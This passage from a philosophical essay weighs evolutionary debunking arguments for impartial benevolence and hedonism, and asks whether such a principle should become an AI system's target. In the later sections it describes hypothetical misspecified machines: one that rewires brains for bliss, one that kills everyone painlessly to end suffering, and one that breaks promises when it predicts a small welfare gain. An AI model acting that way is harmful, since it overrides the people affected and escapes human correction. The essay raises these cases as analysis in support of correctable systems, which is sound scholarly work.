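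Reason might instead confirm what selection made us believe. Kahane reads Parfit as taking this view of pain. But people who favour their own families often say that reason supports them too, and Sidgwick thought egoism was as rational as benevolence. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that these people mistake an evolved feeling for an insight, but a critic can say the same about pain. If De Lazari-Radek and Singer could show by argument alone that partiality does not survive reflection, they would not need the evolutionary argument against it.

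A more modest version of this answer is easier to defend. The belief that pain is bad has a suspicious origin, but it may remain credible on balance because scarcely any belief holds up better on reflection or commands wider agreement. Kahane's dilemma, which treats debunking as all or nothing, does not rule this out. But belief in partiality also commands wide agreement, and many people find it plausible on reflection. It would therefore lose only some of its credibility, and impartial benevolence would not be the only principle to survive.

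Kahane doesn't think that "pain is bad" is true by definition. Someone who denies that pain is bad is saying something intelligible, and a convention about words could hardly make pain horrible.

Third-factor accounts try to explain why our beliefs would match the moral truth even though selection does not track it. Skarsaune's reply to Street, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer mention in a footnote, assumes that pain is bad. Selection made us believe this because creatures that avoided pain did better, so if the assumption is right, selection gave us a true belief. The reply gives no independent reason to accept the assumption. Defenders of such accounts answer that assumptions of this sort are unavoidable, since nobody can show that perception or mathematics is reliable without relying on some of its results.

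Kahane leaves open whether the move is legitimate, but points out that if it is, defenders of partiality can make it too. A mother can assume that she has special reasons to care for her own children, observe that selection made her believe this, and conclude that selection led her to the truth. He advises utilitarians to join the philosophers who resist debunking arguments and to defend utilitarianism on other grounds.

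### Does experience reveal its own value?

Some hedonists think we learn that pain is bad by feeling it. If they are right, this belief has a source that belief in partiality lacks. Someone with a headache may learn by feeling it that it is bad, but she does not learn that it matters more than anyone else's.

The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette proposed a theory of this kind in her dissertation, *Normative qualia and a robust moral realism* (2008), and defended it in a book, *The feeling of value* (2016). She thinks that goodness itself is something we feel, a quality common to all pleasant experiences, and that badness is a quality common to all unpleasant ones. Hedonists usually say instead that pleasure is a feeling with the further property of being good. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things that intrinsically matter*, she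 calls this felt goodness "ought-to-be-ness". She says that creatures that never felt pleasure or pain might still want things, but would not have our concept of intrinsic goodness.

Shame, jealousy and the pain of a burnt hand do not obviously share any one felt quality. Rawlette cites evidence that physical pain and intense sadness involve some of the same parts of the brain, and that opioids relieve both pain and the distress of animals separated from their group. This gives some support to the idea of a common quality, though two experiences could involve the same brain region without sharing a felt quality.

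The philosopher Neil Sinhababu uses a similar idea to argue that pleasure is probably the only good thing. He first argues for moral scepticism. *The epistemic argument for hedonism* describes a scene in the *Odyssey* in which Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, which the poem treats as a minor event in a happy ending. When people disagree about morality, at least one side is wrong, so disagreement this deep and widespread means that many moral beliefs are false. The processes that produce most moral beliefs must therefore be unreliable. His essay *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* adds an evolutionary debunking argument like Street's.

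Sinhababu exempts one process, phenomenal introspection, in which we attend to an experience to find out what it is like. The argument has three steps:

1. Introspection is reliable about matters other than value. It tells us correctly, for example, that our experiences of sound have volume.
2. Introspection also produces the belief that pleasure is good.
3. We should therefore trust that belief, just as Galileo could trust a telescope about Jupiter's moons after it had proved accurate about distant things on earth.

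Sinhababu argues that evolution does not undermine introspection, because creatures that could not tell what they were experiencing would have formed poor beliefs about their surroundings. He concludes that selection favoured accurate introspection, and that our knowledge that pleasure is good came as a by-product. De Lazari-Radek and Singer make much the same argument about reason and benevolence, but Sinhababu's has an advantage because people can check introspection, unlike moral reasoning, against many ordinary cases.

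Sinhababu's argument also supports impartiality without Sidgwick's axiom. If I find that my experiences of sound have volume, I should expect yours to have it too, and if I find that my pleasure is good, I should expect the same of yours. On this view, a belief about what is good escapes debunking, and the equal value of everyone's pleasure follows from it. It does not follow that one should add up pleasures and maximise the sum, and Sinhababu says that hedonists need further principles for that.

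Kahane had questioned the appeal to introspection. He allows that we know by introspection when we are in pain, and perhaps what it is like, but a debunker can allow this too. It is much less clear that we can introspect the *badness* of pain. Realists like de Lazari-Radek and Singer presumably think pain is necessarily bad, and it is unclear how anyone could discover a necessary truth by introspection. Selection would also have disposed us to believe that pain is bad whenever we felt it, so someone who forms the belief while in pain can't be confident that it comes from introspection and not from this disposition.

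The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related objection to people who think value is something over and above the natural world. He argues that direct acquaintance with our feelings would not give us access to such a property.

Rawlette and Sinhababu avoid Carlsmith's objection because they identify goodness with a felt quality, so there is nothing further to detect. But this makes it less clear what follows from discovering that something is good. Almost everyone agrees that pleasure feels good. A selfish man can also accept that a stranger's pleasure has the same quality as his own, and still ask why he should go to any trouble to produce it. Sinhababu's theory does not answer this question because, by his own account, its analysis of moral concepts does not connect them with motivation or with reasons. It therefore does not provide what de Lazari-Radek and Singer wanted, which was a truth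 about what we have most reason to do.

The comparison with the telescope also assumes that moral value is one of the things we can feel, which critics deny. Success with volume and brightness shows only that introspection is reliable about how experiences feel.

Rawlette has her own doubt about hedonism. She is strongly drawn to the thought that caring for another person has value beyond the pleasure it brings to either of them. She suspects this is only a social animal's preference, since she cannot see how we could detect such value, but she admits there may be a way she cannot conceive of.

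De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend hedonism differently, by asking, as Sidgwick did, what is ultimately desirable. They conclude that only conscious experiences have value in themselves. They also acknowledge an unsolved problem about what pleasure is. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach describe pleasure as a gloss that the brain adds to various sensations. If the gloss is one particular feeling, as sweetness is one particular taste, hedonists must explain why only this feeling has value, and why it would be good for a person who did not want it. If pleasure is instead whatever feeling we want for its own sake, what is good for us seems to depend on what we want.

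### What if welfare depends on our attitudes?

If pain is bad *because* we hate it, then the belief that it is bad is true, even though selection made us hate it. According to Kahane, Singer once told him that he would be inclined to give up moral realism if he could not otherwise resist the evolutionary argument against it.

Kahane thinks that this would force Singer to give up impartial benevolence. If our attitudes determine what is right, then evolution does not discredit partiality either, and most people's attitudes are far from impartial. We would have to choose between keeping realism and impartial benevolence without a justified belief that pain is bad, and accepting anti-realism, which preserves the badness of pain but not impartial benevolence. Kahane expects many people to find the second option far more attractive.

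Street's problem returns if we try to keep impartiality by calling an act right when an ideally informed and impartial observer would approve of it. She would presumably approve of maximising welfare, but Jaquet points out that selection shaped our attitudes, not hers. So although our evolved beliefs about what we ourselves disapprove of are likely to be true, those about what she disapproves of could easily be false.

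He prefers a hybrid view of morality and welfare, on which impartial benevolence is true whatever anyone thinks of it, but what is good for a person depends on her own attitudes. Our belief in impartial benevolence survives debunking because selection does not explain it. Selection does explain our belief that pain is bad for us, but that belief is still true because we hate pain.

This view relies on a general claim, such as that a person's good consists in getting what she wants. The truth of that claim does not depend on what anyone wants, so a debunker can ask why we believe it. Jaquet answers that a general desire to satisfy our desires would have had little evolutionary benefit, because each desire already moves us and because some desires, such as a desire for one's best friend's partner, are better left unsatisfied from an evolutionary point of view. He thinks we noticed particular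 cases and generalised from them by reasoning, though he admits this is speculative.

Jaquet also has an argument for the split that does not depend on evolution. We would need to know about Charles Manson's mental life to learn whether his career as a killer was good for him, but not to see that what he did was wrong.

The hybrid view is probably the best reply to Kahane, but it relies more heavily on the principle of benevolence. A stranger's pain is bad for *her* because she hates it, but my reason to relieve it has to come from the principle alone. Reasoning explains the principle's impartiality better than its benevolence.

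It also weakens the claim that impartial benevolence is a simple target for AI. The view is compatible with hedonism if pleasure is liking one's own experiences, but it fits equally well with the theory that welfare is getting what one wants. People want knowledge, freedom, friendship and success for their own children. A system that promoted welfare in this sense would have to learn what everybody wants, which would bring back much of the complexity that advocates of a simple principle hoped to avoid.

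### The remaining choices

Even an agent who has settled on hedonism needs to make several more decisions before she can rank two outcomes. Let p be the pleasure in a being's life and s the suffering. The being then contributes d(p − cs) to the value of an outcome, where c is the weight of suffering relative to pleasure, and d converts the welfare of that kind of mind into a common unit. Impartiality requires that two beings with the same welfare contribute the same amount. It leaves open:

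- *Who counts.* Singer and de Lazari-Radek point out that only a theory of value can say which beings are capable of having a good. On hedonism, insects count if they feel pleasure or pain. If only autonomous action by moral agents had value, most animals would not count. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if it has no welfare.
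- *How to compare welfare between minds.* This is the choice of d. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd argues that the value of a being's conscious experience partly explains its degree of moral status, but this does not tell us how many minutes of a mouse's pleasure equal one of ours.
- *How suffering trades against pleasure.* Sidgwick treated pain as a negative quantity of pleasure, which makes c equal to 1. Singer and de Lazari-Radek used to agree. They became unsure after Adam Shriver argued that the brain handles the two so differently that they may not belong on one scale.
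- *Total or average.* An agent can add up the contributions, or divide the sum by the number of beings.
- *Existing or possible beings.* She can count only those who exist already, or also those who will exist only if she chooses one option over another.

These choices can reverse a ranking. Suppose world A contains 10 billion people with a welfare of 80 each, and world B contains 100 billion simpler minds with a welfare of 30 each. A has the higher average welfare, but B has the higher total, 3,000 billion against 800 billion, so an agent that switches from ranking worlds by average to ranking them by total must switch from A to B.

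Now suppose she still ranks outcomes by total welfare but adopts a theory on which one unit of welfare in a simple mind is worth a quarter of a unit in a person. B's total falls to 750 billion, and A is better again. The ranking changes when d is 800/3,000, or about 0.27. Nobody knows how to measure d well enough to say whether it is above or below that figure for a given kind of mind.

Suppose the people in A are alive today, and B would come about only if they died out and the simpler minds replaced them. If only existing beings count, B has no gain to offset their loss. Or suppose each person in A has 90 units of pleasure and 10 of suffering, while each mind in B has 50 of pleasure and 20 of suffering. With c equal to 1, these give the original figures of 80 and 30. If suffering counts three times as much as pleasure, each person in A contributes 60 and each mind in B contributes −10,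 so B is worse than a world with nobody in it.

| How the agent ranks the worlds | World A | World B | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | 80 | 30 | A |
| Total welfare | 800 billion | 3,000 billion | B |
| Total, with simple minds at a quarter | 800 billion | 750 billion | A |
| Total, counting only existing beings | 800 billion | 0 | A |
| Total, with suffering weighted three times | 600 billion | −1,000 billion | A |

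World B ranks higher only on unadjusted total welfare, the measure hedonistic utilitarians in Sidgwick's tradition would use. But an agent could follow any row of the table and still claim to count everyone's good equally.

The discount for simple minds is the hardest of these to judge. If a welfare of 30 means 30 per cent of the best that a mind of that kind can feel, the agent needs to convert it, because that best may be much less than a person's. But if the 30 is already in the same units as the people's 80, discounting it is partial to minds like our own. Many people will feel that simple minds matter less, but they can't tell from the feeling whether they are correcting a measurement or expressing a bias. Our ancestors gained nothing from concern for simple minds, so selection would explain the feeling in either case. A debunker who rejects the intuition that our own children come first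 therefore has no obvious right to rely on this one.

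## If a principle survives debunking, should an AI be given it?

An engineer could accept that impartial benevolence survives debunking, choose a theory of welfare to go with it, and still have good reasons not to build a system that acts on it. To get from "this principle is justified" to "an AI should act on this principle", she needs four more premises:

- Debunking has eliminated the rival values, and not only made them less credible.
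- Moral realism is true.
- The principle that determines which acts are right is also the one that an agent should use to make decisions.
- The people who build the system may give it a principle that many others reject.

There are serious objections to each of them.

### How much confidence does debunking leave?

Debunking a belief does not show that it is false. Dale and Saad infer that a successful debunking argument lowers our confidence in a moral view and leaves us uncertain which view is right.

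As an illustration, suppose the engineer takes three views seriously: impartial benevolence, a morality that lets people favour their families, and a morality of rights. Before consulting her intuitions, she thinks them equally likely. Each view has strong intuitive appeal, so she multiplies the odds of each by four. The odds are now 4:4:4, and each view still has a probability of one third. If a debunking argument then discredits the intuitions behind partiality and rights, she no longer multiplies the odds of those two views. The odds become 4:1:1, and the probability of impartial benevolence rises to two thirds.

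So impartial benevolence can gain from debunking without new evidence for it. But there is still one chance in three that a debunked view is correct. The engineer should also allow for the debunking argument being wrong. If she is only half convinced by it, her confidence in impartial benevolence should be one half, midway between one third and two thirds. It should be lower still if debunking makes her take seriously a fourth view that her intuitions had led her to dismiss.

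She still has to decide whether to act on the most likely view or give some weight to several. Either way, a confidence of one half is low for a decision she may be unable to reverse.

Dale and Saad mention two alternatives to giving the system whichever principle survives. She could use the system only where the debunked values make no difference. A system that designs batteries, for example, will seldom have to choose between someone's daughter and a stranger. Or she could use the surviving principle only to decide how to handle her uncertainty about the rest.

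How bad it would be for an AI to share our evolved values depends on how wrong those values are. If they are deeply wrong, Dale and Saad say, we should expect such an AI to cause a moral catastrophe, though not obviously a worse one than people already cause by acting on them. If they are roughly right but include some parochial distinctions, the AI would fall short of the ideal but still produce tolerable results. A defender of impartial benevolence will probably say that our values are deeply wrong, and point to how people treat animals and distant strangers. But the debunking argument doesn't establish this, and the judgement already relies on the principle of impartial benevolence.

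None of this justifies falling back on ordinary human values. Dale and Saad imagine an engineer whose values are correct, but whose evidence misleadingly suggests that evolutionary arguments debunk all of them. Intuitively, she shouldn't give the system those values. Even an unsound debunking argument can therefore affect what a careful designer should do.

### What if value depends on our attitudes?

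Street rejects moral realism and offers constructivism as an example of how truths about value could depend on our attitudes. On this view, a person has a reason to do something if she would still judge that she did in reflective equilibrium, after testing all her value judgements against each other.

Evolution supplied many of the judgements a person starts with. This isn't a problem for a constructivist, who doesn't think there were already truths about value that evolution could have led us away from. Street holds that nothing was valuable before life began, and that creatures came to value things because those that valued certain things tended to survive. So partiality's evolutionary origin doesn't discredit it, provided that it withstands scrutiny in light of the person's other judgements.

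Constructivism allows for mistakes. Street describes a man who thinks someone's membership of an "out-group" is a reason to treat that person worse. He is wrong if he would give up this judgement in reflective equilibrium. Reflection might lead some people further, from rejecting prejudice against outsiders to giving everyone equal weight. But on this view, impartial benevolence would be justified only if it fit better with their other values. Its lack of an evolutionary explanation wouldn't count in its favour.

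The engineer would then want a different type of target, namely whatever people would value after reflection. She would also have to decide whose reflection counts, because constructivism ties a person's reasons to their own attitudes, and people who start with different values may still have different values after reflecting.

She can't treat this as a fringe position. In a 2020 survey that 1,785 professional philosophers completed, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism. On a more detailed question that fewer of them answered, 21 per cent favoured constructivism.

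Even if constructivism is true, however, a debunking argument can undermine particular moral beliefs. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose she would give up this belief if she reflected with full information, and that certain facts about evolution explain why. Then evidence for those facts is evidence against her belief. By the same reasoning, partiality survives only if people would keep it after learning where it came from. Most parents would probably still believe they owe their children special care after learning about kin selection, but other evolved attitudes, such as indifference to animals, might not last.

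Some anti-realists also want to preserve the ordinary idea that whole societies can be wrong about morality and can improve. The more their theory resembles realism, the more they need to explain why arguments against realism don't apply to it.

Street answers the objection that evolution may have influenced belief in constructivism too. She imagines an alien investigator who understands what a reason is but whose values are entirely different from ours. The alien could consider the same arguments and reach the same view of what makes value judgements true, so the view doesn't seem to depend on our evolved values. This is a good reply, but it assumes the alien shares our standards for judging evidence, and Street thinks a version of her dilemma also threatens realism about such standards.

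Dale and Saad argue that a designer who starts as a realist would need grounds for believing constructivism before switching to it, even if debunking made the alignment problem look insoluble, because realism may be true even if it makes her task impossible.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, doubts that designers need to settle the matter. He says that in practice they would have to align AI with beliefs about value rather than value itself. He adds that it may be prudent to use a community's moral beliefs even if none is objectively true, because they help people cooperate, and he quotes Greene's description of morality as a set of adaptations with that function. The usefulness that leads a debunker to distrust our moral beliefs is, for Gabriel, a reason to keep them. His reason doesn't cover every evolved value, though, since some set groups against each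 other, as he notes, again citing Greene.

### Should a utilitarian build a utilitarian machine?

A criterion of right action determines which acts are right, while a decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose what to do. The best procedure for reaching a goal may involve not thinking about the goal. For instance, someone who wants to fall asleep does badly if she keeps checking whether she is asleep.

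Railton applies this distinction to consequentialism in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). Under what he calls objective consequentialism, the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good. Under subjective consequentialism, an agent should try to work out which act would do the most good whenever she has a choice, and then do it.

Someone who accepts the objective standard has good reasons to reject the subjective instruction. In an emergency, she may act too late if she stops to calculate. Many choices, such as which shoelace to tie first, are not worth calculating. And if she had to calculate how long to deliberate, she would first have to calculate how long to spend on that calculation, and so on without end. Railton suggests she instead develop habits that usually lead to good results.

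Railton thinks love and friendship can have a place in a consequentialist's life. His character Juan looks after his wife because he loves her, not because he has worked out that this does the most good. When a friend asks about needier people he could help, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have a marriage like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone were always asking who was neediest. But he would try to live differently if he came to think his life was morally indefensible. Railton calls someone like this a sophisticated consequentialist.

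A theory might even imply that people should not believe it. Parfit called such theories self-effacing, and Dale and Saad cite him when they note that a plausible moral view need not recommend itself in all circumstances. If convinced utilitarians judged consequences so badly that they did more harm than people who simply told the truth and kept their promises, utilitarianism would imply that people should be persuaded to give it up, but it could still be the correct account of which acts are right.

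Several of the reasons for indirect methods depend on human limits, and they apply less well to machines. A fast computer can calculate in an emergency, and it has no marriage to neglect. The regress about deliberation does affect it, because no computer has unlimited time. But a utilitarian has more important reasons not to build a machine that follows her own principle:

- She may have misdescribed welfare.
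- Nobody can rely on the promises of a system that will break them whenever it predicts a small gain in welfare.
- Governments and companies that reject its goal may fight the system or rush to build a rival.

Suppose a utilitarian designer values the best possible outcome at 100 and expects a modest system, one that obeys the law and accepts correction, to achieve 60. A system that maximised welfare would achieve 100 if she had specified welfare correctly and −100 if she had not. If p is the probability that she specified it correctly, the maximiser's expected value is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100, which is greater than 60 only if p is above 0.8. If she is 70 per cent sure, the maximiser's expected value is 40, so as a utilitarian she should build the modest system.

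The numbers are invented, and different ones could favour the other choice. If a misspecified maximiser would produce 0 instead of −100, she needs only to be more than 60 per cent sure that she has specified it correctly. So whether utilitarianism counts against a utilitarian machine depends on how likely she is to make a mistake and how bad a mistake would be.

A sophisticated consequentialist machine would not solve the problem of trust. Juan's devotion to his wife depends on his believing that such a life is morally defensible. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that such conditions partly determine what kind of relationship people have, so it isn't enough for a consequentialist to keep the overall good out of his everyday motives. A machine with Juan's structure would keep its promises only while it judged the habit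 of keeping them to be for the best. Anyone who depended on those promises would have to trust its judgement about the consequences, just as they would with a machine that calculated them every time.

A utilitarian who wants a dependable system may therefore have to give it a target other than her own criterion. Some philosophers would object that people must be able to profess a moral principle publicly. She could still profess hers, by explaining openly why she thinks a system with ordinary scruples will do more good.

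### Who has to accept the target?

The choice of target also affects people who think the engineer's criterion is wrong. Gabriel asks how to choose principles for AI without some people imposing their values on others. He thinks it very unlikely that any current moral theory captures the whole truth, but his main argument would apply even if one did. Someone who discovered the true theory could not expect to convince everyone by evidence and reasoning alone, because people can reasonably hold different views about value, which Rawls called the "fact of reasonable pluralism". If she built powerful AI around her theory, she would be imposing it on people who rejected it, which could lead to domination. Gabriel concludes that the problem is "political not metaphysical", and that designers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs can each endorse, perhaps for different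 reasons.

Professional philosophers disagree widely about ethics. In the 2020 survey, which let respondents choose more than one answer, 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32 per cent towards deontology and 31 per cent towards consequentialism. Among the smaller group who answered a question about welfare, 53 per cent favoured an objective list theory, on which some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, 19 per cent favoured desire satisfaction and 13 per cent favoured hedonism. At most about one in eight of this group, then, favoured both hedonism and consequentialism, the combination that makes up hedonistic utilitarianism.

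Philosophers who answered both the 2009 and 2020 surveys moved about four points away from consequentialism relative to its rivals, although much of the debunking literature appeared between the two surveys. The sample is limited because only 23 per cent of those invited completed the 2020 survey, and most of them worked in English-speaking countries.

A debunker can object that philosophers evolved too, so a survey of them only counts intuitions she has already discredited. This is a fair objection to treating the survey as evidence about which theory is true, but Gabriel's argument requires only that people will continue to disagree.

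He considers three ways to find principles that they could accept:

- *Overlapping consensus.* Designers could look for principles that people already share, such as human rights. Rights against violence have wide support but say little about which goals to pursue. Rights to health care or education give more guidance but have less support.
- *The veil of ignorance.* Designers could ask what people would choose if they did not know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel expects them to want safety, some human control and perhaps priority for the worst off.
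- *Social choice.* People could vote, or designers could combine their views by a formula. A vote can make a decision legitimate, but theorists have proved that every rule for combining individual rankings violates some mild condition of reasonableness.

Impartial benevolence has some chance of being chosen under each of these. A person behind the veil of ignorance who was equally likely to be anyone, and who cared only about her own expected welfare, would choose whatever produced the highest average welfare. Most people could probably also agree that a stranger's welfare counts for something, though it would be much harder to get them to agree that nothing else counts.

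The main reply to Gabriel is that people have often accepted grave injustices in their own time. He concedes this, and agrees that it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present morality. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to expect some moral errors to last. Much past progress against discrimination and cruelty happened because the victims protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens cannot do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Engineers might also design digital minds that never complained about their servitude. Impartial benevolence would count the welfare of chickens, and of any digital minds that can fare well or badly, whether or not people approved.

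Agreement can also have causes unrelated to moral insight. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressured it heavily to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Forethought also argues that people with different values agree about goods such as health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may not last once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims more directly. A target that everyone accepts today could therefore leave out the questions they will later disagree about most.

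Utilitarians can also dispute the charge of disrespect. Railton says consequentialists have their own notion of respect, on which everyone's good has an equal claim on us. Debunking may also apply to fair procedures. Dale and Saad point out that if evolution favoured certain beliefs about fairness because they helped people cooperate, that origin might bear on which procedures really are fair. An evolved bias might also explain why a procedure left out the preferences of digital minds.

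These replies show that a fair procedure can select a bad target, but not that a small group of engineers would choose a better one. People who defended past injustices were often just as sure of their principles, and a group that imposes its doctrine on everyone else is less likely to learn from their objections.

A compromise would be to let people choose the target within limits. Gabriel accepts that designers may have to build in constraints against oppressive practices, even practices that a particular society widely supports. Dale and Saad suggest that a successful debunking of prejudice against other species could justify protecting animals and AIs regardless of what the group prefers. Equal concern for everyone's welfare would then restrict what voters could choose, without being the system's only goal. But whoever imposed those limits on voters who reject them would need to justify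 their right to do so.

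## Is impartial benevolence easier to specify and train than human values as a whole?

Simplicity is a reason to choose impartial benevolence only if the principle remains simple once its terms are defined. "Maximise welfare" is a short instruction, whereas nobody could finish a list of everything people care about. But "do what people value" is short too, and an engineer programming a machine from scratch could use neither instruction until she had defined "welfare" or "value".

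### What makes an instruction short

How much an instruction must spell out depends on what its recipient already knows. A chef needs only the words "make a béarnaise", while a beginner needs the recipe. Let L(T | B) be the length of the shortest description that would convey a target T to a machine with background knowledge B. The claim that impartial benevolence is simpler then becomes

L(impartial benevolence | B) < L(human values | B).

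Impartial benevolence and human values as a whole would both need enormous definitions for a machine that starts with only arithmetic and logic. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's explanation that programming languages have no term for happiness. A programmer therefore has to define it in other terms, then define those terms, and so on until she reaches mathematical operators and memory register addresses.

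Petersen points out that even "maximise paperclips" leaves open much of what counts as a paperclip. It doesn't specify whether to include staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they snap at the first use. It also doesn't specify whether a clip still counts if it will never hold any paper because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more clips.

Impartial benevolence has one advantage, at least when combined with hedonism. A hedonist has to define only pleasure, while a pluralist who values pleasure, knowledge and freedom has to define all three and say how to weigh them against each other. So the hedonist has fewer chances to make a mistake. If an engineer has a 90 per cent chance of getting any one definition right, and her mistakes are independent, her chance of getting all ten right in a list of ten is 35 per cent.

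How much this matters depends on how the goods combine. Suppose an engineer has a nine in ten chance of defining any given good correctly. If there are ten equally important goods, the value of an outcome is their sum, and the system puts the same effort into each, she can expect to secure nine tenths of the value and will almost never lose all of it. With a single good, she can expect the same share, but has a one in ten chance of getting nothing. If losing any one good spoils the rest, she is much worse off with ten goods than with one, because all ten definitions must be right.

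Counting definitions also makes hedonism look simpler than it is. A hedonist still has to decide which beings count, how to compare pleasure between minds and how to weigh suffering, and could get any of these wrong. Impartial benevolence without hedonism also needs the pluralist's full list of goods.

### What a literal machine would do with a simple theory

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a thought experiment to illustrate how much can depend on one definition. A genie with practically unlimited power announces that it will return in fifty years, ask you for a set of moral principles, and enforce them throughout the universe forever. It takes every principle literally, without the common sense a person would bring to it.

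Muehlhauser and Helm think a sufficiently powerful AI would resemble this genie. They consider what it might do with several simple goals:

| What the engineer specifies | What the machine could do |
|---|---|
| The most human pleasure, defined by activity in the brain's "hedonic hotspots" | Alter people's brains so that lying motionless on the ground gives them the greatest pleasure |
| The most reward, whether in brains or in computers | Build trillions of tiny minds and turn each one's reward signal up as far as it will go |
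| The least human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| The most satisfaction of human desires | Rewire people to want only to lie on the ground |

Some of these cases are objections to a moral theory, and others are objections to a definition. If hedonism is true, a population lying on the ground in bliss may be what an engineer should want, and anyone who recoils from it is disagreeing with hedonism. The case of the tiny minds is an objection to the definition, because a reward signal in a computer may involve no feeling at all. The machine would then have filled its surroundings with things that even a hedonist considers worthless. To prevent this, the engineer would have to specify what distinguishes a felt pleasure from a signal that only reinforces behaviour, and nobody knows how to do that.

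Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that human values are complex, and cite psychological evidence that people don't know their own values well. In one experiment, researchers asked men which of two women's faces they found more attractive, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Very few noticed, and those who didn't notice explained why they had preferred this face, for example by saying that they liked her smile. People who know so little about their own preferences can hardly specify them for a machine.

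But human values might become simpler on reflection. Many of them are accidents of evolution and culture, and Muehlhauser and Helm wonder whether they would still want to eat ice cream regularly if they could choose their own preferences. They suggest giving a machine the values people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wanted to have. A debunker has reason to like this idea, since reflection might remove the values that evolution explains, and she wouldn't have to decide in advance that only benevolence will remain. Muehlhauser and Helm leave open whose values to extrapolate and how.

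### Goals that a machine has to learn

Petersen argues that nobody can build a complex final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake) into a machine in advance, so the machine will have to learn it. This seems to favour a simple principle, because engineers might be able to write it down directly. But Petersen thinks simple goals are more dangerous, because of what learning a final goal would involve.

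A machine can learn that mining ore is useful by checking whether mining helps it achieve a further goal. It can't check a final goal this way, because a final goal serves no further goal. If the machine revises its final goal to meet a deeper standard, that standard was already its real final goal. If it revises the goal without such a standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing.

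Petersen's answer is that a machine can fill in a vague goal by looking for coherence among its beliefs, its plans and the possible versions of the goal, much as people work out what they "really" want. In one formal version of this, which Bostrom takes from Daniel Dewey, the machine considers many utility functions, or rules that assign a value to every outcome. If pᵢ is the probability that the function Uᵢ is the right one, the machine values an outcome x at

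p₁U₁(x) + p₂U₂(x) + p₃U₃(x) + …

A machine that gave equal probability to hedonism and to the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare would weight them equally. So its engineer wouldn't need to know which theory was right, but she would need to give the machine a criterion for judging between them. Petersen calls it a mystery how anyone could specify one in detail.

Petersen thinks that a machine might become ethical by learning what its designers' instructions mean. To interpret a vague instruction, the machine would look at why its designers gave it, and their goals would lead it to consider other people's. Since software can copy and divide itself, the machine would also find no sharp line between its own future versions and other agents. It would end up trying to fit everyone's goals together, which Petersen considers a plausible description of ethical reasoning.

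Petersen gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical. Even that seems too high, because a machine could learn why its designers wanted paperclips without starting to act on their reasons. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who sought to maximise suffering could be thoroughly coherent.

Petersen's argument also doesn't cover simple goals. If engineers could describe a paperclip exactly, the machine would have nothing left to learn about its goal and no reason to consider what anyone had intended. In that case, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble".

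This creates a dilemma for someone who chooses impartial benevolence because it is simple. She could define welfare as something precise, such as a particular pattern of neural activity. That goal would be simple enough to write down, but if she had picked the wrong pattern, nothing in it would lead the machine to correct the mistake. Or she could leave "welfare" with its ordinary meaning and let the machine learn what the word involves. But this would bring back the difficulties of learning, which a simple goal had seemed to avoid.

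### What language models change

Large language models learn from a great deal of text, in which people often discuss what is good or bad for one another. This gives them much of the background knowledge that an engineer would otherwise have to spell out.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that part of the alignment problem is easier than MIRI's researchers had expected. He recalled an essay by one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a genie grants your wish to get your mother out of a burning building by throwing her out of it. OpenAI's GPT-4, however, generally follows what people intend rather than just their literal words, and it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett expected that engineers would soon be able to ask such a model how good an outcome was and use its answers as a "human value function" about as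 accurate as an ordinary person's judgement.

MIRI's researchers, in Barnett's summary, reply that they never doubted that an AI could understand human values, and that the hard part is making it pursue them. Barnett agrees that GPT-4 doesn't solve that problem, but argues that MIRI had also expected specifying the values in a usable form to be hard. He quotes the institute's 2017 research agenda, which does call it implausible that anyone could write out an operator's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks. The agenda also illustrates the difference between understanding a goal and pursuing it with the example of people who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

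The choice between targets depends more on how much easier it has become to specify complex values than on who predicted what. A model that has learned the concept of welfare has also learned the concepts of fairness and friendship, and an engineer can refer to any of them in a word. Barnett thinks the complexity of human values now implies little more than that machines must learn them, because nobody can write them out by hand. If he is right, impartial benevolence has lost most of any advantage it had in being easier to specify.

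Impartial benevolence may be harder to convey to a model than ordinary morality. People who write about their children, friends and countries mostly take partiality for granted, so a model that learns about goodness from them will probably learn a partial version. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a similar problem with general instructions. A model has to infer the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, so it may favour the perspectives most common there, and engineers may struggle to notice this before deploying it. Engineers would have to train away more of the model's usual interpretation of goodness to get strict impartiality than to get ordinary decency.

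An ordinary person's judgement is also too low a standard for impartial benevolence. It is good enough for rescuing someone's mother, but not for deciding how many shrimps' suffering would equal a person's, or whether a language model has any welfare. Most people have never considered these questions, and experts disagree. A model can learn all the competing opinions from text without learning which is correct.

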